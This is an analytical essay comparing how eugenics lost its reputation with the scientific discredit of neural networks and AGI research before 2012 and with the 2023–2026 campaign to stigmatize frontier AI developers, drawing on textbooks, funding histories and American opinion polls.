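Eugenics lost its laboratories, laws and name at very different times. The Carnegie Institution closed the Eugenics Record Office in 1939, Sweden kept its sterilization law until the end of 1975, and Britain's Eugenics Society did not drop "eugenics" from its name until 1989. If horror at the Holocaust had caused the decline, most of these changes should have come soon after 1945. But individual institutions cannot settle the question, because each had its own funders and disputes. Word counts, library catalogues and textbooks show more generally when people turned away from eugenics.

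### The word in books and libraries

Google's Ngram Viewer counts words in about 5.2 million digitized books, roughly 4 per cent of all books ever published. The website Textbook History, whose author collects old American biology textbooks, used it to find that "genetics" overtook "eugenics" in 1934 and that use of "eugenics" fell steeply from the late 1930s. *The Strange Case of Eugenics* (Tennis, 2012) used the same tool and found that the word had fallen out of favour by the 1960s but became more common again after the 1990s.

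The fall therefore began before the Nazi killings. The later rise doesn't necessarily mean that approval grew, because such counts include books that condemn eugenics as well as books that recommend it. *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics* (Paul, 2016) reports that histories of American eugenics became rare in the 1950s, revived in the 1960s and multiplied after 1985. Historians and other critics probably account for much of the word's recent use.

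Tennis also traced how eugenics was classified in the Dewey Decimal Classification, which many libraries use to shelve books by subject. From 1911 its editors listed eugenics as a biological science, close to genetics, and they still did in the 1942 edition. In the 1950s they removed it from the sciences, and librarians had to put new books on eugenics under other headings, such as social science. The editors avoid moving subjects because libraries then have to reshelve their books, so opinion had probably changed some years earlier.

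### Eugenics in biology textbooks

Textbook History examined 83 high-school and 43 college biology textbooks published in the United States between 1904 and 1973. The author scored each book from 0, for those that ignored or opposed eugenics, to 5, for those that promoted it most harshly. The author admits that the scores are subjective, but they provide much broader evidence than the history of a single society or laboratory.

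Enthusiasm for eugenics peaked between 1925 and 1935 and then faded over about thirty years. In the Textbook History database, the average score of high-school books fell from 2.8 in the 1920s to 2.6 in the 1930s, 2.3 in the 1940s, 2.1 in the 1950s and 1.7 in the 1960s, with no sudden drop at the end of the war. College textbooks even became more favourable for a time, averaging 2.7 across seven books from 1940 to 1944 and 3.9 across seven from 1949 to 1952. These samples are small and include several editions of the same books, but the scores are hard to reconcile with a general revulsion in 1945.

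Some authors answered the scientific critics. Geneticists had calculated that sterilization would reduce rare recessive conditions very slowly. In 1949 Wolfgang F. Pauli of Bradford Junior College compared people who opposed it for this reason to a lazy gardener who refuses to weed because he can never remove the last weed. Claude Villee, a Harvard professor, praised California's sterilization programme in his college textbook as late as 1962, and removed the word "eugenics" only in 1972. Others dropped the subject earlier. Benjamin Gruenberg, who had promoted eugenics in the 1920s, left it out of his high-school textbook in 1944. Textbook History claims that every college textbook mentioned eugenics from the mid-1940s on, but its own database lists two books from 1957 that did not use the word.

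In 1960, the most popular high-school textbook, *Modern Biology*, called eugenics "a young science". In 1965, it dropped the word from the main text but kept much of the content under the heading "population biology".

Part of this slow retreat had nothing to do with Nazi crimes. High-school publishers cut back on evolution to avoid offending Christian fundamentalists, and often cut eugenics along with it. Textbook History attributes the final retreat to changing ideas about race after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. The *Dynamic Biology* series fits this explanation fairly well. In 1933 and 1943 its authors wanted the country to turn away immigrants of "defective stock", but by 1959 they had dropped this advice and added a statement against racism to the reading list. They still wanted to stop the "feeble-minded, criminal, and degenerate" from having children,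 so racism had become harder to defend in a classroom than selecting who should reproduce.

### When the word became shameful

By the early 1950s, the word "eugenics" embarrassed some human geneticists, including James Neel and Lionel Penrose. But Frederick Osborn chose it for the title of a new journal in 1954, so it probably didn't repel every reader he wanted.

To many people outside genetics, eugenics seemed dead rather than shameful. Paul reports that the historian Mark Haller, who published a history of American eugenics in 1963, later recalled that writing about it had felt like writing about phrenology or witchcraft. Critics had little reason to accuse anyone of supporting a doctrine that seemed to have no followers.

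That changed after Arthur Jensen's 1969 article on race and IQ. Ramsden describes how critics in the 1970s again treated eugenics as the model of bad science used to support discrimination. Osborn's society removed "eugenics" from its journal's title in 1969 and from its own name in 1972, the year Villee dropped the word from his textbook. Even then the taboo was incomplete, since North Carolina kept the word when it renamed its sterilization board the Eugenics Commission in the early 1970s. Many geneticists had lost respect for the word by the 1930s, but it became a common public accusation only around 1970.

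### What the historians' explanations leave out

Daniel Kevles argued in *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985) that the Holocaust made eugenics "virtually a dirty word" (quoted by Ramsden). His argument explains the embarrassment of geneticists such as Neel better than it explains the losses of the 1930s or the textbooks of the 1950s. Kevles was writing about the word, and did not think that every eugenic practice had ended. He called prenatal testing and similar techniques a "new eugenics".

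Other changes in the 1940s besides the Holocaust could also have weakened eugenics. In Britain, eugenicists had worried chiefly about a class of paupers who they thought passed on their failings. The historian Pauline Mazumdar, quoted in *Is routine prenatal screening and testing fundamentally incompatible with a commitment to reproductive choice?*, argues that this class disappeared with the welfare state and economic growth, and that eugenics in its original form could not survive without it. The British society's loss of members after the war fits both her explanation and stigma from the Holocaust.

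Allen stresses the scientific criticism of American eugenics from 1913 onwards, which came early enough to explain why geneticists withdrew. Some of it was purely technical. In 1936, for example, a committee of the American Neurological Association dismissed much of the work on inherited mental illness, including Charles Davenport's, as invalid. Philip Pauly, quoted in Textbook History, offers a simpler explanation, that biologists left mainly because of "a dearth of innovation", which would make boredom a bigger factor than shock.

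Ludmerer also puts the geneticists' break with eugenics before the war, but he thinks "social rather than intellectual events" mainly prompted their public attacks. The geneticists objected first to the use of genetics to justify the 1924 immigration act and then to Nazi policy. L. C. Dunn, who had served on Carnegie's review committee in 1930, visited Germany and then wrote to the institution's president in July 1935 about what happened there when a government put a programme ahead of the evidence. So moral objections to Nazi eugenics were already influencing scientists a decade before the camps were liberated, and they are hard to separate from scientific objections.

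The dates do not always support Ludmerer's emphasis on Germany. He thinks dismay at German events helped to change the *Journal of Heredity*, which had published many uncritical articles on eugenics. But Dunn was already complaining in March 1933 that the journal printed propaganda, and William Castle of Harvard replied that he would gladly see it give up eugenics altogether. The Nazis passed their sterilization law only in July. The complaints continued an older dispute over standards, and German policy probably made it easier for the critics to win.

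Scientific criticism had much less effect on the law. Most of the world's sterilization laws date from the 1930s or later, according to Paul. Recent historians think the Depression strengthened the case for sterilization, which was expected to save money, though earlier ones thought it had weakened eugenics by ruining people whatever their supposed genetic worth. Indiana passed its law in 1907 and kept it until 1974, by which time it had sterilized about 2,500 people, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute. *Race biology* describes a similar delay in the Nordic countries, where geneticists had largely abandoned racial classification by the late 1930s and universities renamed their departments in the 1950s, but the sterilization laws lasted about fifteen years after that.

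Other historians doubt that eugenics collapsed at all. Bashford's *Epilogue* (2012) traces it after the war into genetic counselling, infertility research and medical genetics, and Ramsden traces it into population control. The founding of the American Society of Human Genetics in 1948 and the Population Council in 1952 fits their account. But Paul points out that historians now find more continuity partly because they use a broader definition of eugenics.

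Her example is Paul Popenoe, a eugenicist who opened a marriage counselling institute in Los Angeles in 1930 and later endorsed the Nazi sterilization law. Haller and Ludmerer thought Popenoe was moving away from eugenics when he turned to counselling. Later historians thought he was pursuing the same aim by more acceptable means. Either way, he opened the institute too early to have been escaping postwar stigma.

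### Seven kinds of loss

The cases differ in how much stigma contributed, and in how much survived.

| Mechanism | Case and date | Loss | What continued | Part played by stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal by a patron | Eugenics Record Office, 1939 | The main American eugenics laboratory | Carnegie's genetics department; the family records | Moderate: links with Germany embarrassed Carnegie, but its reviewers already thought the research poor |
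| Scientific discredit | American and British geneticists, 1913–1939 | Support from leading geneticists | Sterilization laws; many geneticists' hope of improving heredity | Small before the immigration debate of 1924, moderate afterwards |
| Removal of staff | Otmar von Verschuer, 1946–1951 | About five years in university posts | His twin research and, from 1951, his career | Large but temporary |
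| Renaming | American Eugenics Society, 1972 | The word "eugenics" | The members' interests and policy | Large |
| Absorption by a successor field | American human genetics, from 1948 | Eugenicists' hold on the study of human heredity | Many of the questions and some of the leaders | Moderate: medicine and fear of radiation did more to build the new field |
| Legal repeal | Sweden, 1975 | A law that had allowed compulsory sterilization | Voluntary sterilization | Small: consent replaced compulsion in the 1950s, and the worldwide scandal came in 1997 |
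| Exclusion from journals | *Journal of Heredity*, 1933–1939 | An outlet for uncritical articles on eugenics | The journal and its work on genetics | Moderate: geneticists objected to propaganda as well as to poor research |

Stigma was the main cause in only two cases, Verschuer's exclusion and the American society's change of name, and neither stopped the work for long. In the other cases, another factor, such as poor research, a new director or a better-funded alternative, either mattered more than stigma or made it effective.

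### The label, the organizations, the research and the aims

Stigma damaged the word "eugenics" most. Scientists could study heredity or try to reduce genetic disease without using the word, so they lost little by dropping it. The effect on organizations varied. The Eugenics Record Office closed, but both national societies survived for decades.

Eugenics changed more than its name, but more of its aims survived than its public disgrace would suggest. Few scientists after the 1970s defended compulsory sterilization, but many still hoped to reduce the number of children born with serious hereditary diseases. Disgust at coercion and racism made the state's role in reproduction much harder to defend, while many people still accepted parents making their own choices.

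The best evidence for Geoffrey Miller's claim that stigma can slow a science comes from human genetics. Ludmerer finds that research in the field nearly stopped in the United States in the 1930s. Technical problems were a major reason, but many geneticists also avoided the field because they expected others to use it for political ends. When the Dight Institute for human genetics opened in Minnesota in 1941, one physician refused to help until he was sure it was not a cover for eugenics.

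The slowdown in human genetics lasted perhaps fifteen years and was much milder in Britain, where Penrose, J. B. S. Haldane and Lancelot Hogben kept working on human heredity while attacking the eugenicists. Penrose turned down a research grant when money was very scarce because it came from the Eugenics Society. In the United States, the field was already recovering in the 1940s, before radiation research brought it new money. The stigma had deterred careful scientists who disliked eugenics, while committed eugenicists such as Harry Laughlin carried on until their money ran out.

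## Neural networks and AGI as disreputable subjects before 2012

AI research has lost its standing more than once. In the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, funders in Britain and the United States decided that it had promised too much, and researchers call the lean years that followed "AI winters". Neural networks, the method behind today's frontier models, were out of favour for most of the period from 1969 to 2012. A few critics had moral objections, notably Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who argued in 1976 that there were jobs computers should never do. Most critics thought the work was unproductive rather than immoral, so AI's history shows how scientific discredit affects a field when there is little moral stigma.

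### The Lighthill report of 1973

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, worried that AI researchers were not delivering the results they had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for his opinion of the field. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) traces the request to quarrels among the senior staff at Edinburgh, one of the country's two main centres of AI research. Edinburgh also wanted the council to buy it an American computer, according to the overview in the *Lighthill 1973 Report* archive.

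Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics and claimed no previous acquaintance with AI, as the American computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill spent 39 working days on his own review of the field. He divided it into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two, which included building general-purpose robots. He expected the first two to do well separately and research in the bridge area to die out. He wrote that no part of the field had produced discoveries with "the major impact that was then promised".

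Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, it has 100,000 possible plans of five steps and 10 billion plans of ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead in the same time. He concluded that programs would succeed only in narrow subjects where people supplied detailed knowledge.

Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered this apparently independent review at an early stage. Donald Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, complains that the council's own experts had recommended more support for machine intelligence in June 1972, and that Flowers put one outsider's opinion above theirs. Michie had founded AI research at Edinburgh and lost more than anyone from the report, but his complaint fits the documents Agar cites. It also resembles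 what happened at the Eugenics Record Office, where a change of president at one funder mattered more than years of expert advice.

Michie's robot project lost its funding in February 1973, although its robot, FREDDY II, could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Michie says most of the scientists who lost their jobs found new ones overseas. By 1979 Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff, according to Williams (2024).

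That figure exaggerates the effect of the Lighthill report. One of the three founders, Richard Gregory, had left for Bristol in 1970, before Lighthill began. After an internal review in 1974, the university gave Michie a separate unit, and the third founder, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, chose to move to Sussex. Two more researchers joined Edinburgh's computer scientists in 1979. So some of the missing staff were still doing related work elsewhere or under another name for the work.

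The Lighthill report's reputation did more harm than its text. Martin Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a government research board, compares the board in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) to a jury whose members were grateful to anyone with a strong opinion. Most people in British science had not read the report, which praised some AI programs, but they knew that Lighthill was against AI. Geoffrey Miller expects moral stigma to spread in much the same way, among people who have not examined the work themselves.

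British AI recovered after about ten years, partly because of research done during the lean period. At Edinburgh, David Warren developed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national plan for intelligent computers. The British government responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15, and an official reviewer estimated that Alvey had added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI across the country. Howe also credits expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists, with ending the distrust. One of them, XCON, helped DEC configure the computers it manufactured.

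### Cuts in the United States

American funders had already given up on one part of AI. The government stopped supporting machine translation in 1966, after an unfavourable report from a committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, spent about $15 million on speech recognition between 1971 and 1976 and then let the programme end. Budgets tightened in those years partly because of disappointment and partly because Congress had ruled in 1969 that military research money must serve a military purpose, a rule that hurt many kinds of basic science.

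In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative to produce military AI and keep the country ahead of Japan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, puts its cost at a billion dollars. DARPA's AI research in this period led to a program that planned military transport during the Gulf War, so the institute goes too far in calling the initiative a universally acknowledged failure. But the agency cut its AI spending from 1987, and the market for specialized AI computers collapsed at about the same time because cheaper machines could run the same software. In his reply to critics in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Lam cited a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* headline about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry.

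### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

A neural network consists of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version, the perceptron, at Cornell in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of such machines.

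The simplest example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The perceptron's output is 1 if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*

and 0 otherwise. It learns the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t* from examples. Suppose we want an output of 1 when exactly one input is 1. Two zeros must give 0, so *t* cannot be negative. Each input must be enough on its own, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both be greater than *t*. But then their sum is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly gives 1 when both inputs are 1. No amount of training can help.

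An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit, *h*, is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* > 0.5. Researchers knew in 1969 that extra layers could do this, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be unproductive, but they hadn't proved it.

People later remembered the book as proof that neural networks could not work. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this account became accepted because it helped legitimize a rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. Minsky was a leader of symbolic AI and competed for the same money, so the dispute involved boundary work, or defining which research is legitimate, as well as mathematics. When neural network research revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history.

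Some researchers kept working on neural networks, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg in Boston, and Kunihiko Fukushima, who developed one for recognizing images at the laboratories of Japan's public broadcaster. Bernard Widrow of Stanford applied his learning rule to antennas and to removing echoes from telephone lines, uses that didn't require anyone to believe in thinking machines. Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 under Longuet-Higgins, who had lost faith in neural networks and urged him to change subject. Hinton refused, and later found more sympathetic colleagues among psychologists in San Diego.

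In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a way of training the middle layers. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 Harvard thesis. The twelve-year gap is some of the best evidence that the field's bad reputation slowed its progress, although the computers of 1974 would have limited what anyone could do with the idea. Lam reported that by 1990 companies were selling neural network software and Intel was selling a chip for it.

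### The second slump and the Canadian money

This revival did not last. In 2000, the organizers of the main neural network conference pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, according to a 2003 paper by Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft. The reviewers may have been judging the results fairly, since other methods were easier to train and often worked as well on the small datasets of the time.

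The commercial success of neural networks at one narrow task did not convince researchers who worked on others. Yann LeCun had built a network at Bell Laboratories that read handwritten numbers. By the end of the 1990s it was reading more than 10 per cent of American cheques, yet most machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, according to a 2015 review in *Nature* by LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

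Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports small groups of scientists working on long-term questions, gave him a fellowship. In 2004 it agreed to fund a programme on neural computation, which Hinton directed and whose members included LeCun and Bengio. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly for meetings and collaboration, while universities paid the members' salaries. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio credit this group with reviving interest in networks of many layers from about 2006.

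They called the work "deep learning". The name referred to the networks' many layers, and it also avoided the phrase "neural networks", which many reviewers distrusted. The group had new training methods as well as a new name, unlike the American Eugenics Society, which changed its name without changing its policy. But the group's members and basic idea were the same.

### Avoiding "artificial intelligence" and "AGI"

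Michie writes that the officials behind Alvey launched it in "scrupulous avoidance" of the term "artificial intelligence" and funded "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead. He thinks the new name also restricted the research, because it covered planning and logic programming but not machine learning. Howe gives a more innocent explanation for the similar term "knowledge-based systems", which he says described work combining AI with other disciplines. Not everyone avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Howe's department had it in its name from 1974 to 1998, and in 1983 he founded an Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute to serve companies.

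The habit of avoiding the term "artificial intelligence" lasted in the United States. In 2005 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided it when the field was at its lowest point, for fear of being seen as wild-eyed dreamers. They could say they worked on machine learning, speech recognition or robotics instead, though the work was often much the same.

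The idea of matching human intelligence had an even worse reputation. Lam wrote in 1990 that few people would still defend the "extreme view" that AI was destined to surpass human ability. The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997 but did not catch on. In the early 2000s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel adopted it for a book of essays at Shane Legg's suggestion. Goertzel also helped to start a series of small conferences on the subject.

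Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a researcher on the "lunatic fringe". He remembered a lot of eye-rolling at conferences even in 2010, when he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Founders of a successful company have reason to exaggerate how much doubt they overcame, but Lam's remark shows that the doubt was real. They still raised money, and one of their first investors was Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, which later backed the embryo-screening company Nucleus. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By 2024, *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart) could describe AGI and human-level AI as "one of the dominant ways to imagine the future potential of AI", though some researchers still avoid the term "AGI".

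### What ended the low standing

Neural networks regained their reputation by producing results that other people could use. Speech researchers adopted deep networks from about 2009, and by 2012 Google was using them in Android phones. That year Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a public contest in which programs labelled photographs. Their network's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the best competitor. Rivals could see the scores and copy the method, and most of them did so within a few years.

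Good results can end scientific discredit because it rests on a prediction that the work will fail. They would not persuade someone who thinks building AGI is wrong, and might strengthen the objection. The history of neural networks is therefore a poor guide to how long a moral stigma would last, but better evidence of how little a discredited line of research needs to survive. A few dozen committed people, some university posts and a patient funder were enough, and none of them had to persuade the rest of the field.

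They also needed very little computing. Krizhevsky trained the 2012 network in about six days on two graphics cards made for computer games, which cost roughly $500 each. Each card could do at most 1.6 trillion operations a second, so the whole run took no more than

2 × 1.6 × 10^12 × 518,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 operations

Anthony Aguirre estimates 10^25 operations for GPT-4, about six million times as many. A small group with a modest grant could still work on an unpopular idea, but it could not train a frontier model.

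## The campaign to make frontier AI work disreputable, 2023 to 2026

Before 2012, most critics of neural networks thought the research would fail, but since 2023 the most determined opponents of frontier AI have feared that it will succeed. Some want its developers to feel ashamed of their work. By late 2026 Americans had become much more negative about AI, but there was little sign that they condemned the people building it, or that the laboratories had lost any staff to stigma.

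### Miller's call to ostracize AI developers

In his 2023 essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, Geoffrey Miller predicted a backlash that would draw on fears familiar from *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. In September 2025 he tried to start one with a speech at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff (Miller 2025, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*). He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all the people who have ever lived, would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived it. He wanted governments to shut down its development everywhere, along with "a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build" it. He called the developers traitors to their nation and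 "threats to our kids".

In online posts, Miller argued for blaming individuals because people judge other people more readily than abstractions such as an arms race. He added that nobody believes a warning about extinction from someone who stays friendly with those causing the danger. He also thought stigma could work faster than a treaty. Opponents can't take away developers' salaries, but they can make the jobs less prestigious. Miller would forgive developers who resigned, told the public what they had seen and joined the opposition. Some eugenicists had an easier way back to respectability, since they could do similar work as human geneticists.

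Miller also blamed investors, lobbyists and people who defend the industry on social media. He blamed safety researchers employed by the laboratories too, accusing them of making the companies look responsible. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, supported social penalties for people responsible for frontier development but not for everyone associated with AI. He gave self-driving cars as an example of work that deserved no stigma. Miller largely agreed about narrow AI, and is himself chief science adviser to a company that uses AI to match people who want to marry.

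Habryka's distinction resembles the boundary work that Gieryn described, except that here the field's critics draw the line. The distinction is hard to apply inside a laboratory. For example, a researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell.

Another participant wanted to condemn the work but not the workers, citing a story from the Talmud in which Berurya tells her husband, Rabbi Meir, to pray for an end to sins, not sinners. This approach gives developers more reason to quit, because they can accept that a project is evil and keep their self-respect by leaving it, which is harder if they have been called evil themselves. Miller answered that a decade of polite persuasion, some of it by well-meaning people who joined the companies, had not slowed the companies down.

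### Statements, protests and boycotts

The best-known public appeals have asked for a pause or a ban without attacking researchers personally. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No major laboratory announced such a pause. In October 2025 the institute organized a petition to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

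In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October 2026 leaders of companies building frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Miller treats such warnings as evidence of guilt, since the executives carry on with the work, but other people may see them as a sign of responsibility. An accusation of recklessness also has less force against someone who has already admitted the danger, and few leading eugenicists admitted that their own work was dangerous.

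A few protesters have taken greater personal risks. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. The strikes attracted press coverage, but neither company stopped developing frontier models.

One of Miller's online critics thought boycotts more promising than ostracism. AI developers mix mainly with people who share their views, the critic argued, and few people know a developer they could shun, but anyone can change their browser or search engine. Goffman's account of people insulated from stigma supports the point about developers' social circles. Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people would not suddenly give up Gmail or Windows. A boycott of one company may also move customers to another. In early 2026 the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel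 their ChatGPT subscriptions in protest at OpenAI's political links, but anyone who switched to Anthropic's Claude was still paying for frontier research.

Miller hoped that religious leaders would join him, and told the conference that AI companies wanted to create a false god. He quoted Pope Leo XIV, who had said in 2025 that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice, and labor". Leo devoted his first encyclical, in May 2026, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. But while Miller wanted AI scientists ostracized, Leo urged them to be cautious, and in October he offered them advice on guiding the technology's development, Catholic World News reported.

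### The claim that AGI descends from eugenics

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes a different moral case against AGI, made by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's research on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children and declined in the 1970s. The second emerged in the 1990s, when new technology seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. They connect the two through transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits. Twentieth-century eugenicists first developed this belief.

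Gebru and Torres link transhumanism to six other movements, including effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. The seven movements' initials spell "TESCREAL." Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive the race to build AGI, and point out that Sam Altman and Elon Musk belong to several of the overlapping communities. Wealthy sympathizers have given the movements tens of billions of dollars. Gebru and Torres also see the old eugenics in the movements' preoccupation with IQ and in support for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*.

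James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing transhumanism, objected in 2023 that the new term TESCREAL lumped together movements with very different politics. The historical link between eugenics and transhumanism is sound. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society around 1960. The link to AI research is weaker, because neural networks came largely from psychologists and engineers who wanted to understand the brain or build useful machines. Transhumanism may explain why some founders and investors wanted AGI, but it does much less to explain why thousands of people work for them. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI shares these views.

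Their practical objection does not depend on the history. They argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build tools with well-defined uses.

Even if the public accepted that AGI research descends from eugenics, the field might not suffer much. Behavior genetics had much closer ties with eugenics and still grew. The argument also divides AI's critics. Gebru and Torres think that talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm they already do, while Miller uses the threat of extinction to justify the stigma. Many of the people who first warned about that threat belonged to effective altruism or rationalism, two movements that Gebru and Torres condemn.

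### What Americans have told pollsters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all five. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, the ratio of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life to people more excited than concerned rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in June 2026. Pew changed its wording slightly, from "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence (AI)", but that probably cannot explain so large a shift.

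Two polls from September 2026 asked about the pace of AI development and its danger to humanity. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the first, for which the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. The second is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Few pollsters have asked directly about morality, but Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports an online survey of 1,000 people that did so in early 2025.

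| Poll | Question, in brief | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | Does AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 53% | Not offered | 34% |
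| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% | Not offered | 25% |
| Verasight, 28 February–6 March 2025 | How moral is AI, on a scale from 1 to 7? | 36% | 39% | 25% |

The question behind the 73 per cent was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those asked, 38 per cent said they were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may be too strong, because some people will say they are somewhat concerned about any terrible possibility an interviewer raises. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports lower figures of 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives.

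YouGov also found a political split that did not exist in 2023, when 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. Concern among conservatives, whom Miller was trying to recruit, has hardly changed since then, though one speech was unlikely to change a national poll. A majority of Republicans, 54 per cent, still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 76 per cent of Democrats.

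More Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent chose to slow it down and 30 per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that people wanted slower development but not a halt. A year earlier, however, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, but its result may differ mainly because of the choices offered. Someone who would support a pause if asked only about that may still prefer a slowdown when given the option.

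Opinion of AI is more favorable in most other countries. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

### Whether Americans blame the people who build AI

Miller's strategy depends on people condemning those who work on AI, and most polls do not measure that. A woman can fear losing her job to AI and still be proud of a son who works on it at Google. In the Verasight survey, only 8 per cent of respondents called AI "extremely immoral", and they were judging the technology rather than the people who make it.

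Some opposition to AI is moral. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that between 6 and 44 per cent of people opposed AI outright, depending on how it would be used. Most of these opponents said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. This suggests a moral conviction, because someone weighing harms against benefits should be open to evidence of benefits. But the researchers asked about uses such as art, legal work and romantic companions, and a person who thinks an AI girlfriend is wrong may have no opinion about the engineers who trained the model.

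The same researchers studied 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that the press wrote about AI in moral terms at least as much as it did about vaccines and genetically modified food, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). The sharpest increase came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, several months before Miller's essay, so his campaign cannot have caused it. Genetically modified food is a mixed precedent for him. Moral opposition helped keep most such crops out of European fields, but American farmers now grow them on most of their maize and soybean land.

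Distrust of AI executives comes closer to what Miller wants. Quinnipiac found that 45 per cent of Americans had no trust in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 per cent did not have much. Young adults are especially hostile. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins 2026) describes a CNBC poll of more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34, in which 69 per cent did not trust Sam Altman to act responsibly on AI and 70 per cent did not trust Elon Musk. But the most distrusted of the nine men in the poll were Alex Karp, who runs the military and police contractor Palantir, and the investor Peter Thiel. Neither runs a frontier laboratory, so many respondents were probably judging the men's politics or their other businesses.

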